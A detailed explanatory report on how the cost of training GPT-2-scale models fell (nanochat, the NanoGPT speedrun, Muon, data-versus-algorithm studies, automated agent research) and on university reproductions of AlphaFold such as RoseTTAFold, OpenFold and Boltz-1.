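CORE is noisy, though. Karpathy trained the 2.02-hour model seven times with identical settings, and the scores in nanochat's *Leaderboard* range from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven fell below GPT-2's score, although the average, 0.2571, was just above it. A group that paid for one run would have had a fair chance of narrowly missing the target. The next record beat GPT-2's score by a wider margin, averaging 0.269 over five runs.

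The 2024 run was judged by a different test. Karpathy compared that model with GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and did not evaluate it comprehensively. The 2019 and 2026 models both have scores on the CORE tests, so the 600-fold figure is a cleaner comparison than either of the two steps within it. At face value, the cost fell 64-fold up to July 2024, or 2.2-fold a year, and then 9-fold in the next year and a half, or about 4-fold a year, but some of that acceleration may come from the change of test.

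### Dividing up the savings

Hans Gundlach, whose team ran the LSTM and Transformer experiments, estimated what lay behind the fall to $672. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, first compares chip prices. A TPU v3 device had a peak of about 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour, and an H100 in 2024 had 1,979 trillion for $3.44:

(1,979 ÷ 3.44) ÷ (420 ÷ 8) = 11

Gundlach rounds this to 10. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, while Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion for a model of the same size, which cut the FLOP by a factor of roughly 3. Dividing $50,000, a high estimate of the original cost, by 10 and by 3 leaves about $1,670. Karpathy paid $672, which is lower by another factor of 2.5, or 2.1 if the original cost was $43,000. Gundlach settles on about 2.25 and attributes it to savings that do not reduce FLOP, mainly higher utilisation.

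This calculation uses too high a speed for the H100. The chip's peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is for 8-bit arithmetic, but Karpathy's 2024 program used 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is half as high. With the 16-bit peak, cheaper chips account for a factor of 5.5 instead of 11, and better use of the chips accounts for a factor of about 4.

The formula for converting FLOP into dollars also covers the January 2026 run, for which nanochat records a training compute of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For the two earlier runs, the rule C = 6ND gives the FLOP, assuming 100 billion and 30 billion tokens. Utilisation is then the value that makes the formula match the run's cost.

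| Run | FLOP | Peak FLOP per dollar | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 12% | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, July 2024 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 41% | $672 |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 50% | $73 |

Over the seven years, the FLOP needed fell about 22-fold, the peak FLOP a dollar could rent rose 6-fold, and utilisation rose 4-fold. On a log scale, the drop in FLOP needed accounts for about half of the total saving. Utilisation cannot rise 4-fold again, because a run that already achieves 50% can at most double it.

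The FLOP needed to reproduce GPT-2 fell 22-fold, or about 1.55-fold a year. Much of the well-known 2.5-fold annual fall in cost therefore came from chips and software, and the gain from algorithms and data was well below the 2.8-fold a year estimated for language models in general.

OpenAI's token count is the least certain number in the table. GPT-2's training text came to about 10 billion tokens, but OpenAI never said how many passes it made through them. Epoch AI's database, which Gundlach quotes, lists outside estimates of 12, 20 and 100 passes and uses 20. A hundred passes would have needed more FLOP than 32 devices could perform in a week even at full speed. Gundlach assumed 10, partly because 20 would leave no room for improvement in chip utilisation. But that problem comes from using the 8-bit figure for the H100. With the 16-bit figure, 20 passes imply a plausible utilisation of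 24% in 2019 and a 44-fold fall in the FLOP needed, or 1.7-fold a year. Gundlach warns that prices and the number of passes could each be wrong by a factor of four.

Almost all of the 9-fold fall in cost between 2024 and 2026 came from a 6.5-fold reduction in FLOP, since the hardware was the same and the rent fell only from $3.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Both runs used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, so better text explains little of the reduction. The newer program updates most of its parameters with the Muon optimizer. Three-quarters of its layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, which saves computation. It also has about 150 million extra parameters that it looks up in a table instead of multiplying, so they add almost no FLOP. Karpathy took most of these ideas from a public contest to train the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. *N-gram hinted language modeling*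 (Brunborg, 2026) cut the contest record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Its developers trained it on much more text, including synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions like those in benchmarks. This supports the claim that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, but training old and new designs on both old and new data, with compute held fixed, would be a fairer test than comparing finished models.

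Patel and Han did this in September 2026, in the experiment that produced the earlier figure of 1.57-fold a year for small runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe (the network design, the training algorithm and its settings) and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 2019 text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

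Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven collections at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and traced how scores rose with compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best balance between model size and data. They split text into tokens the same way for every model.

Losses on different collections aren't directly comparable, so they compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten mostly multiple-choice tests. They then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the curves of score against compute.

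| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Yearly factor | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The error ranges cover one standard deviation. Patel and Han think the true uncertainty for the recipes is larger because they could carefully tune only the learning rate. OLMo-2's developers had already published good settings for small models, which may have given the newest recipe an advantage.

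The combined gain of 15-fold is hard to reconcile with the separate gains, which multiply to 44. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, a group that already had the newest text would have gained only another 1.25-fold (15 ÷ 12) from six years of better recipes. Yet Patel and Han also report that the two kinds of improvement barely interact. In their grid of test scores, adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the text explains 88% of the variation. These findings can both be true, because equal steps in score need not correspond to equal savings in compute. Still, how the gain divides between text and recipes is less certain than the combined rate, which is very close to the 1.55-fold a year implied by Karpathy's run.

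The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which consist of ordinary English and barely measure knowledge of patents. Tests of coding or advanced problem-solving could change the ranking, as could a different choice of recipe or collection for each year.

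Gundlach had disputed the broader claim months before this experiment. GPT-2's developers trained it on a small text collection many times over, while later reproductions train on each page about once and choose the amount of text to suit the model. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with more text of the same quality, and attributes much of the saving to better use of data and a factor of perhaps 2 to 4 to better text.

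That is a good explanation of why the original GPT-2 needed so much compute, but it cannot explain Patel and Han's 12-fold gain. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute-optimal model under the Chinchilla results has about 290 million parameters and trains on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so training hardly had to repeat any text. The gain must come mostly from the text itself, including how closely it resembles the tests. Gundlach raises the same possibility about FineWeb-Edu, which may suit HellaSwag particularly well without being better for every purpose.

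Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many improvements in model design save no compute in a small run but make a very large run possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure that benefit. It also leaves out data that companies buy from human experts or generate with other models, and everything after pretraining.

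### Public data and the cost of curation

The easiest gains for a university to obtain come from public text. The largest single saving among Karpathy's records, a 27% cut in training time, came from replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset released by NVIDIA that other users need only download. Another contributor to the project first noticed that the change worked.

Producing such a collection takes more computation than training the model. Scoring 15 trillion tokens of web text with a 100-million-parameter filter would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the forward passes alone, about 70 times as much as Karpathy's January run. That is roughly 2,100 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $5,800 at the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour. A university cluster could do it in an afternoon, but a group with one eight-chip machine would need 11 days before it could test whether the filter had helped.

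Each candidate then needs a trial. Karpathy tried several other collections, including ones from DataComp-LM and the OLMo project, and all gave worse results than FineWeb-Edu. Small trials are affordable. One run for each of Patel and Han's 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost about $300 on rented H100s, not counting extra tuning runs. But small trials don't always predict what happens in larger runs. Karpathy's 12-layer test model worked best with half as many tokens per step as the 26-layer model needed, and correcting the setting for the larger model produced the record of 5 February.

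Universities can therefore contribute to public data at the scale of GPT-2. It is harder for them to match the data that companies commission. Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply it, each had annual revenue of around $1 billion in 2025.

### What the price leaves out

The $73 covers one successful run, excluding time spent on evaluation and logging. It also excludes data preparation and the later training that turns the model into a chatbot. The seven repeats of the 2.02-hour run alone cost about $340.

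Searching for improvements can cost far more than the final training run. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training tools, used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips and 10,000 runs to shorten a record for the smallest GPT-2 from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. At $3 an hour, that search would cost $42,000, almost as much as OpenAI's original run. The price of a run also excludes salaries. At $5,000 a month, one month of a researcher's salary would pay for 125 runs at the March record. OpenAI's $43,000 excludes these costs too, so the 600-fold ratio is a fair comparison, but a research group has to pay them all.

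GPT-2 is also a very low target by now. According to nanochat, talking to the finished model is like talking to a kindergartener. In September, an individual with a larger budget could train a 3.8-billion-parameter model to a CORE score of 0.384 in 43 hours on eight B200s (Vergnes, 2026, *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*). That run used about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 35 times as much as Karpathy's in January. Its $998 price works out to $2.90 per chip-hour. The same run would cost almost $3,300 at the late-November B200 price of $9.52 per chip-hour.

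Meanwhile, the cost of frontier training rose almost as fast as the cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but even that threshold is 2.3 million times the compute of Karpathy's $73 run.

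## The NanoGPT speedrun: research on a single eight-GPU machine

Many of Karpathy's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which entrants use eight H100s, about what a single research group might have. Runs are cheap enough for a student to try dozens of ideas, so the contest tests whether researchers with small budgets can develop new methods as well as copy old ones.

### From 45 minutes to under seven seconds

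Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, sets out its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024). A model with about 124 million parameters must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. That loss is equivalent to choosing each token from about 27 equally likely options. Entrants may change the network, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the code, but not the text. Because the loss varies slightly between identical runs, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average meets the target.

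The speedrun started from a 2024 program by Karpathy that trained a model on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rental cost of one run fell from $16 to 52 cents. The official time excludes compiling the code, which took about five minutes on the first launch of an early 2025 version.

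| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A correction to attention from a Yale class |
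| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by Recursive's automated system |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9 | Brunborg's method based on n-grams (short sequences of tokens) |

### Where the ideas came from

With help from an AI coding tool, METR sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Imported ideas, which contributors applied directly from a paper or software library, made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. On a log scale, imports account for more than half of the total speedup. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were based on inventions.

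METR also rated how original each idea was and found that fairly simple changes, such as switching to FlexAttention when it came out, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with research that others had already paid for.

In July, METR (2026) estimated that the records up to April had taken about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate is rough because it relies on an AI model's guesses, corrected using interviews with two leading contributors. Those two had set 25 records between them, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing. They said contributors commonly tested ideas on a single H100 and rented a full machine only for the final experiments.

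Some contributors had no research position. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is an account by a hobbyist who worked outside AI, paid for the computing and came up with most of the improvements behind that drop in 2025. One change, which saved about three seconds, gave each chip the beginnings of at least 16 documents at every training step so that no single long document dominated an update.

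### A record from a Yale class

Three students in a Yale course on AI infrastructure set the 81.2-second record, beating the previous one by 0.6 seconds. One of them, who blogs as djdumpling, describes the successful change and many of the failures.

The change concerns attention, where part of the result for each token repeats information about that token that the network already carries forward by another route. A published method called Exclusive Self-Attention removes this part:

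y ← y − (y · v)v

Here y is the output of attention for a token, and v is the token's own contribution, scaled to length 1. The students first applied the method in full to three layers, but the average loss was 3.28155, just above the target. They then let training choose how much to remove:

y ← y − tanh(α)(y · v)v

Each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, has its own adjustable number α. The function tanh keeps the strength of the correction between −1 and 1. Because α starts at zero, the new network initially behaves exactly like the old one. The final version used 36 of these numbers across six layers. It lowered the loss enough for the students to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps.

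They ran each version ten times on a machine with eight H200s:

| Version | Steps | Seconds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 |
| Previous record with fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 |
| With the correction | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 |

The correction adds about a second of computation, but the shorter schedule saves more than that. Without the correction, the old program does not reach the target on the shorter schedule.

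The new version's losses had a standard deviation of 0.00105, so the test statistic against the target is

t = (3.28 − 3.27865) ÷ (0.00105 ÷ √10) = 4.1

If the true average loss were exactly 3.28, ten runs would give an average this low only about 0.14% of the time, which meets the contest's 1% rule. The blog presents this probability as the result of a Welch test comparing the new average with the previous record's. But that comparison gives a t of only about 1.3, so the runs do not establish that the new version has a lower loss than the old version run at its full length. The record does not depend on that, and at 1,410 steps the new version's advantage over the old one is far larger than the noise.

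The students tried about two dozen other ideas, most of which made things worse. Halving the width of some layers saved about 13 seconds but raised the loss by 0.04. Starting with short passages of text should have saved about three seconds, but each change of length made the computer recompile the program. Several optimizers failed because they rely on averages that need more than 1,500 steps to build up. They might still help in longer runs, so methods that fail in a contest this short may be useful at larger scale.

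After a first trial of an idea, the students tested it with eight runs. Eight runs cost about $4 at the October transaction price for H100s, excluding compilation, so a class can afford to test many ideas that fail.

### Muon's path to large models

Muon is the contest's clearest contribution to frontier training. Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices, or rectangular grids of numbers. AdamW, the standard optimizer, scales the update to each number separately. Muon instead adjusts the update to a whole matrix in four steps:

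1. Add the newest gradient, which gives the direction that would reduce the loss, to a fading total of earlier gradients. This total is the momentum.
2. Divide the momentum matrix by its overall size to get a matrix X.
3. Apply X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.
4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the parameters.

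The third step makes the update more even. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If a few directions are much stronger than the rest, they dominate the update and the network learns little along the others. Each repetition changes a strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. After five repetitions, strengths of 0.9 and 0.05 become about 0.68 and 0.76, so an 18-fold difference almost disappears. An exact calculation would make all the strengths equal, but Jordan found that this approximation worked well enough while adding less than 2% to the training time. In the contest, Muon needed about a third fewer tokens than the older optimizer.

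Jordan and collaborators worked out much of the design in even smaller experiments, as part of a contest on the CIFAR-10 collection of tiny images. The method of evening out the strengths came from a theoretical paper by Bernstein and Newhouse, which Bernstein sent to the team as a draft.

The Chinese company Moonshot then adapted Muon for large language models. One of its changes rescales Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, so developers can reuse settings already tuned for AdamW. PyTorch now offers this change as an option. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a further modified version called MuonClip. METR also lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, as having adopted Muon.

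This is strong evidence that cheap experiments can produce ideas that frontier labs use, although researchers still disagree about how much Muon improves on a carefully tuned AdamW at large scale. A company still had to find out whether the method worked in a trillion-parameter model and make the necessary changes.

### How much compute earlier innovations needed

Muon could be an exception, so a broader sample is useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including some carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the training compute of all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. Some papers gave too little information to work out both figures.

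About half of the innovations would have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. A separate limit on total compute, equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, would also have allowed about half.

The experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on machines with eight chips each. Renting that much compute now costs about $77, at 40% utilisation and $2.74 per chip-hour. FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data through memory, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $1,200. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, required hardly any FLOP, but its developers needed the combined speed of about 50 H100s to test it, so a single group could afford the total computation and still lack the machines.

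The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76), while computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. The 500-chip university cluster would take two months to do that much computation, and renting the compute would cost $1.9 million. Small groups' prospects may therefore be worse now than past evidence suggests.

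Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less hardware could have run smaller experiments or waited longer for results, so some innovations above the limit might still have been possible.

### A slower rate, and tricks that stay small

Gundlach spread the speedrun's gains up to early 2026 over the seven years since GPT-2's release and found that efficiency, measured in FLOP, had improved 1.61-fold a year at this model size. Training time fell about 6.5-fold a year from the contest's start in 2024, but many early entries were catching up with published research. The 1.61-fold rate excludes gains from better data because the contest fixes the training text. Gundlach roughly estimates that including those gains would raise the rate to 2.2-fold a year, still below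 the 2.8-fold found for language models in general.

Training time has fallen faster than the FLOP needed for training. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training the small GPT-2 had become 707 times faster since 2019 on the same hardware, or about 2.6-fold a year. Whitfill estimates that the FLOP needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Gundlach's rate. The remaining speedup, roughly 20-fold in total, came from faster software and less precise arithmetic. Nearly all of this remaining speedup came before the contest, since Karpathy's starting program already used the chips efficiently.

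These estimates predate the October record of 6.7 seconds. If FLOP fell as much as training time did, that record would raise the rate since 2019 to about 2.4-fold a year, so a single unusual entry can change the trend considerably.

Some of the gains also shrink in larger models. Jordan thinks methods that impose extra structure on the network are unlikely to scale. One example is softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's scores for the next token can be. When Jordan used the October 2024 version to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, whereas the same version trained the small model about 3.5 times faster than the starting program. Gundlach also found slightly larger gains in smaller models and suspects that some entries rely on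 settings that work only at one size.

### The price of automated search

AI agents can now run many of these experiments themselves. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. By April 2026, agents had shared credit with people for four records. One of these agents, Station, discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

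When METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each for model use and computing, the best two made the March program only 1–1.5% faster. METR estimates that people achieve a 1% improvement for about $2,500 of labour. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's setup encouraged waste. If agents take over more of the work, compute, rather than ideas, could limit progress, which would favour groups with more chips.

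Prime Intellect's search shows what that could cost. It spent the 14,000 H200-hours described earlier on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but none of their new ideas worked, and they needed new human records to keep improving. The company used its idle chips, but a university group with one eight-chip machine would need 73 days of continuous use for the same search. Renting H200s at the late-November price of about $6.50 an hour would cost $91,000, more than 20 times what either of METR's interviewees spent. At the $1.94 per chip-hour estimated for a busy university-owned H100 server, the search would still cost $27,000.

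Later agents needed less computing. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models and no internet access. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of training steps needed from 3,290 to 2,726 in 8.7 days on eight H200s. The human record was 2,600. Renting the GPUs for Claude's run would cost about $11,000 at the same price, excluding the charge for using the model. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect was not confident that methods from this kind of contest would work in larger models.

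## University reproductions of AlphaFold

The speedrun uses a model far below the frontier, but in protein structure prediction, university groups trained models that came close to matching the best in the world, and later did match them.

### What AlphaFold 2 achieved

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory takes months to years. By 2021, researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins but knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. They had been trying for more than 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its sequence alone.

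Every two years, the CASP contest tests how well methods predict newly measured protein structures that are not yet public. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest, CASP14. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 in the contest's overall ranking, and the runner-up, a University of Washington group, scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

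AlphaFold 2 first searches public databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences. If two positions in this alignment tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. One part of the network passes information back and forth between the alignment and a table describing every pair of amino acids. Another part uses the result to predict the atoms' positions. The network then takes its prediction as input and refines it.

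DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then for four more days on longer stretches of protein. Google's $8 hourly price, used earlier for GPT-2, buys eight cores, so the run would have cost

16 × 264 hours × $8 = $33,792

DeepMind trained five versions of AlphaFold 2, plus an earlier model to produce extra training data. If each took a full run, training them cost about $200,000 in total, not counting the experiments that led to the design. GPT-3, from the same year, cost at least $4.6 million to train.

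### RoseTTAFold

The University of Washington group set out to reach accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's before DeepMind had published its method. According to *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), the group knew from DeepMind's conference presentation that AlphaFold 2 worked directly on sequence alignments, used attention, exchanged information between sequences and distances, refined the atoms' coordinates, and trained all these parts together. They had to work out the details themselves and tried many designs. The best, RoseTTAFold, processes sequences, distances and three-dimensional coordinates side by side, passing information among all three.

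RoseTTAFold appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper and about seven months after the CASP14 results. It was clearly more accurate than the group's own second-placed entry in that contest, but less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives average TM-scores, read off a chart, of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The TM-score measures how closely the overall predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough to help researchers work out four protein structures from X-ray data that they had been unable to interpret using known structures.

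Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware might explain the remaining difference in accuracy by restricting the size of the models they could try. Memory limits also forced them to train on pieces of proteins totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind's extra computation at prediction time probably explains little of the difference. DeepMind had used several GPUs for days on individual contest predictions, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming card after a database search. But Jumper and colleagues later found that AlphaFold 2 was almost as accurate, and eight times faster, without averaging over repeated runs.

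RoseTTAFold trained on 64 V100 GPUs for four weeks, and Microsoft donated cloud computing time. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of its estimate for AlphaFold 2. However, that figure matches 30% utilisation of the V100 without its specialised matrix circuits, which peak at 125 trillion FLOP/s. If the run used those circuits at the same utilisation, the total was 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's. RoseTTAFold is therefore weak evidence that the university group trained more efficiently than DeepMind.

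### OpenFold

In 2021, DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 2 and its trained parameters, but not the training code or the alignments used to train it. Other researchers could use the model but could not easily retrain it for new tasks. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team led from Columbia and Harvard rebuilt the missing parts and trained the same design from scratch.

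*OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) reports that producing over 16 million alignments took more than four million hours of computation, although training needed only a small fraction of those alignments. The training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100s, or roughly 47 days if all the chips ran continuously.

OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2 in accuracy. On nearly 200 recent proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues report average scores of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold 2 on lDDT, a measure based on the distances between nearby parts of the protein, with a maximum of 1. On 90 targets from the 2022 CASP contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6 on another accuracy scale, a difference well within the margin of error.

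| Model | Training hardware | Chip-hours | Score | AlphaFold 2's score on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one version | 64 TPU v3 chips (128 cores) | 17,000 | – | – |
| RoseTTAFold | 64 V100s | 43,000 | 80.3% (TM-score) | 90.2% |
| OpenFold | 44 A100s | 50,000 | 0.911 (lDDT) | 0.913 |

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the training time, and 95% after 2,500. At the $1.67 per A100-hour implied by the $20 GPT-2 run, reaching those levels would cost about $2,500 and $4,200, compared with $83,000 for the full run. The early models missed some rarer structural features but were good enough for experiments, so the team did many short training runs to see how much data the design needs. A model trained on 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the measured structures, scored 0.64. The original AlphaFold, trained on over 100,000 chains,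 had a median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

OpenFold depended partly on DeepMind. About three-quarters of its training examples were structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had produced the equivalent examples with an earlier model of its own, but the OpenFold team considered training such a model too expensive. OpenFold is therefore partly a case of distillation. The dependence was probably modest, since 15 short training runs using only measured structures averaged 0.866, compared with 0.907 for the full model on the same test.

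After training the model, the team found several small errors, including one that had withheld some of the reference structures from it during the longest training stage. Retraining would have cost too much, so the published model kept this flaw and does worse on some tasks that depend on such structures.

### Open models after AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind presented in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind described the method in detail but kept the training code private. According to *Protein structure prediction and design for high-throughput computing*, users must register to obtain the trained parameters, which research institutions can use under non-commercial terms.

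In November 2024, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, with its code, data and parameters free for any use (Wohlwend, Corso et al., 2024, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*). The group started from DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 3 and trained its model for 68,000 steps with 128 examples each. AlphaFold 3 took nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples each, which required about four times the computing time. The paper had co-authors from two drug-discovery companies, Genesis Therapeutics and CHARM Therapeutics. The group also reused OpenFold's collection of about 270,000 predicted structures instead of producing its own.

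Wohlwend and colleagues attribute part of the saving to changes in the model's design and in how they prepared the data. One change lets what the model learns from the alignment reach its table of amino-acid pairs sooner. But they tested the changes only on smaller models, because repeated full-size runs were too expensive. Some of the saving may also have made the model less accurate. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better on average across 541 test structures, probably because it had trained on additional predicted structures for DNA and RNA. For contacts between proteins, and between proteins and small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error.

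A model can be accurate on average and still make physically impossible predictions, such as structures with overlapping atoms. Only 43% of Boltz-1's top predictions passed basic physical checks, compared with about 58% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's developers then added a procedure that steers the model away from impossible shapes during prediction. This raised the pass rate to 97% without retraining the main network.

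The group's next model, Boltz-2, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, which is useful for finding drugs. *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz‑2 via Pair Representation Scaling* lists June 2023 as the end of Boltz-2's training data and September 2021 as the end of AlphaFold 3's. A test on structures published between those dates would therefore favour Boltz-2 even if its methods were no better.

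Open models have not caught up with AlphaFold 3 on every task. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, cites the FoldBench test, in which AlphaFold 3 was well ahead of the other models at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Even so, it succeeded in only 47.9% of cases and gave a high-quality answer in only 13.4%.

Making predictions with these models takes little hardware. *AI‐Based Prediction of PROTAC‐ and Molecular Glue‐Mediated Ternary Complexes* describes running AlphaFold 3 on a PC with one gaming graphics card. Groups need to train a model if they want to change how it learns, but not if they only want predictions.

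### Why the reproductions succeeded

The best-supported explanation for why universities could reproduce AlphaFold 2 is that its training run was small. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilisation could perform in 11 days. Actual runs were less efficient. If OpenFold needed about the same number of FLOP, its A100s ran at about 5% of their peak speed. AlphaFold 2 has only 93 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2, but it produces very large intermediate results that strain a chip's memory. Even at 5% utilisation, the eight H100s would finish in about three months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models have an upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP, 33,000 times AlphaFold 2's total.

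Public data was just as necessary. All these models learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that experimental laboratories had built over decades. DeepMind could not have quickly bought a much larger collection, because each structure takes a long time to measure. Leading language models, by contrast, also learn from private material that companies pay experts to write.

Comparing RoseTTAFold with OpenFold gives some idea of how much published methods help academics reproduce a model. The RoseTTAFold group was very experienced but had only an outline of AlphaFold 2, and it came close to AlphaFold 2's performance in seven months. The OpenFold team had the full paper, the code and AlphaFold 2's own predictions, and it matched AlphaFold 2's performance, though its training was still running during much of the 2022 contest. The comparison is imperfect because OpenFold also had newer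 chips. Frontier language-model companies now publish much less about their methods than DeepMind did about AlphaFold 2 and 3.

Donated computing helped both projects. OpenFold's donors included NVIDIA, Stability AI, the non-profit Flatiron Institute and a public supercomputing centre in Texas. But renting the hardware for its training run would have cost about $83,000, which a large research grant could cover, so the project could probably have gone ahead without donations, though more slowly and with more difficulty. By contrast, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million on H100s rented at $2.74 an hour each and run at 40% utilisation, and few donors could give that much.

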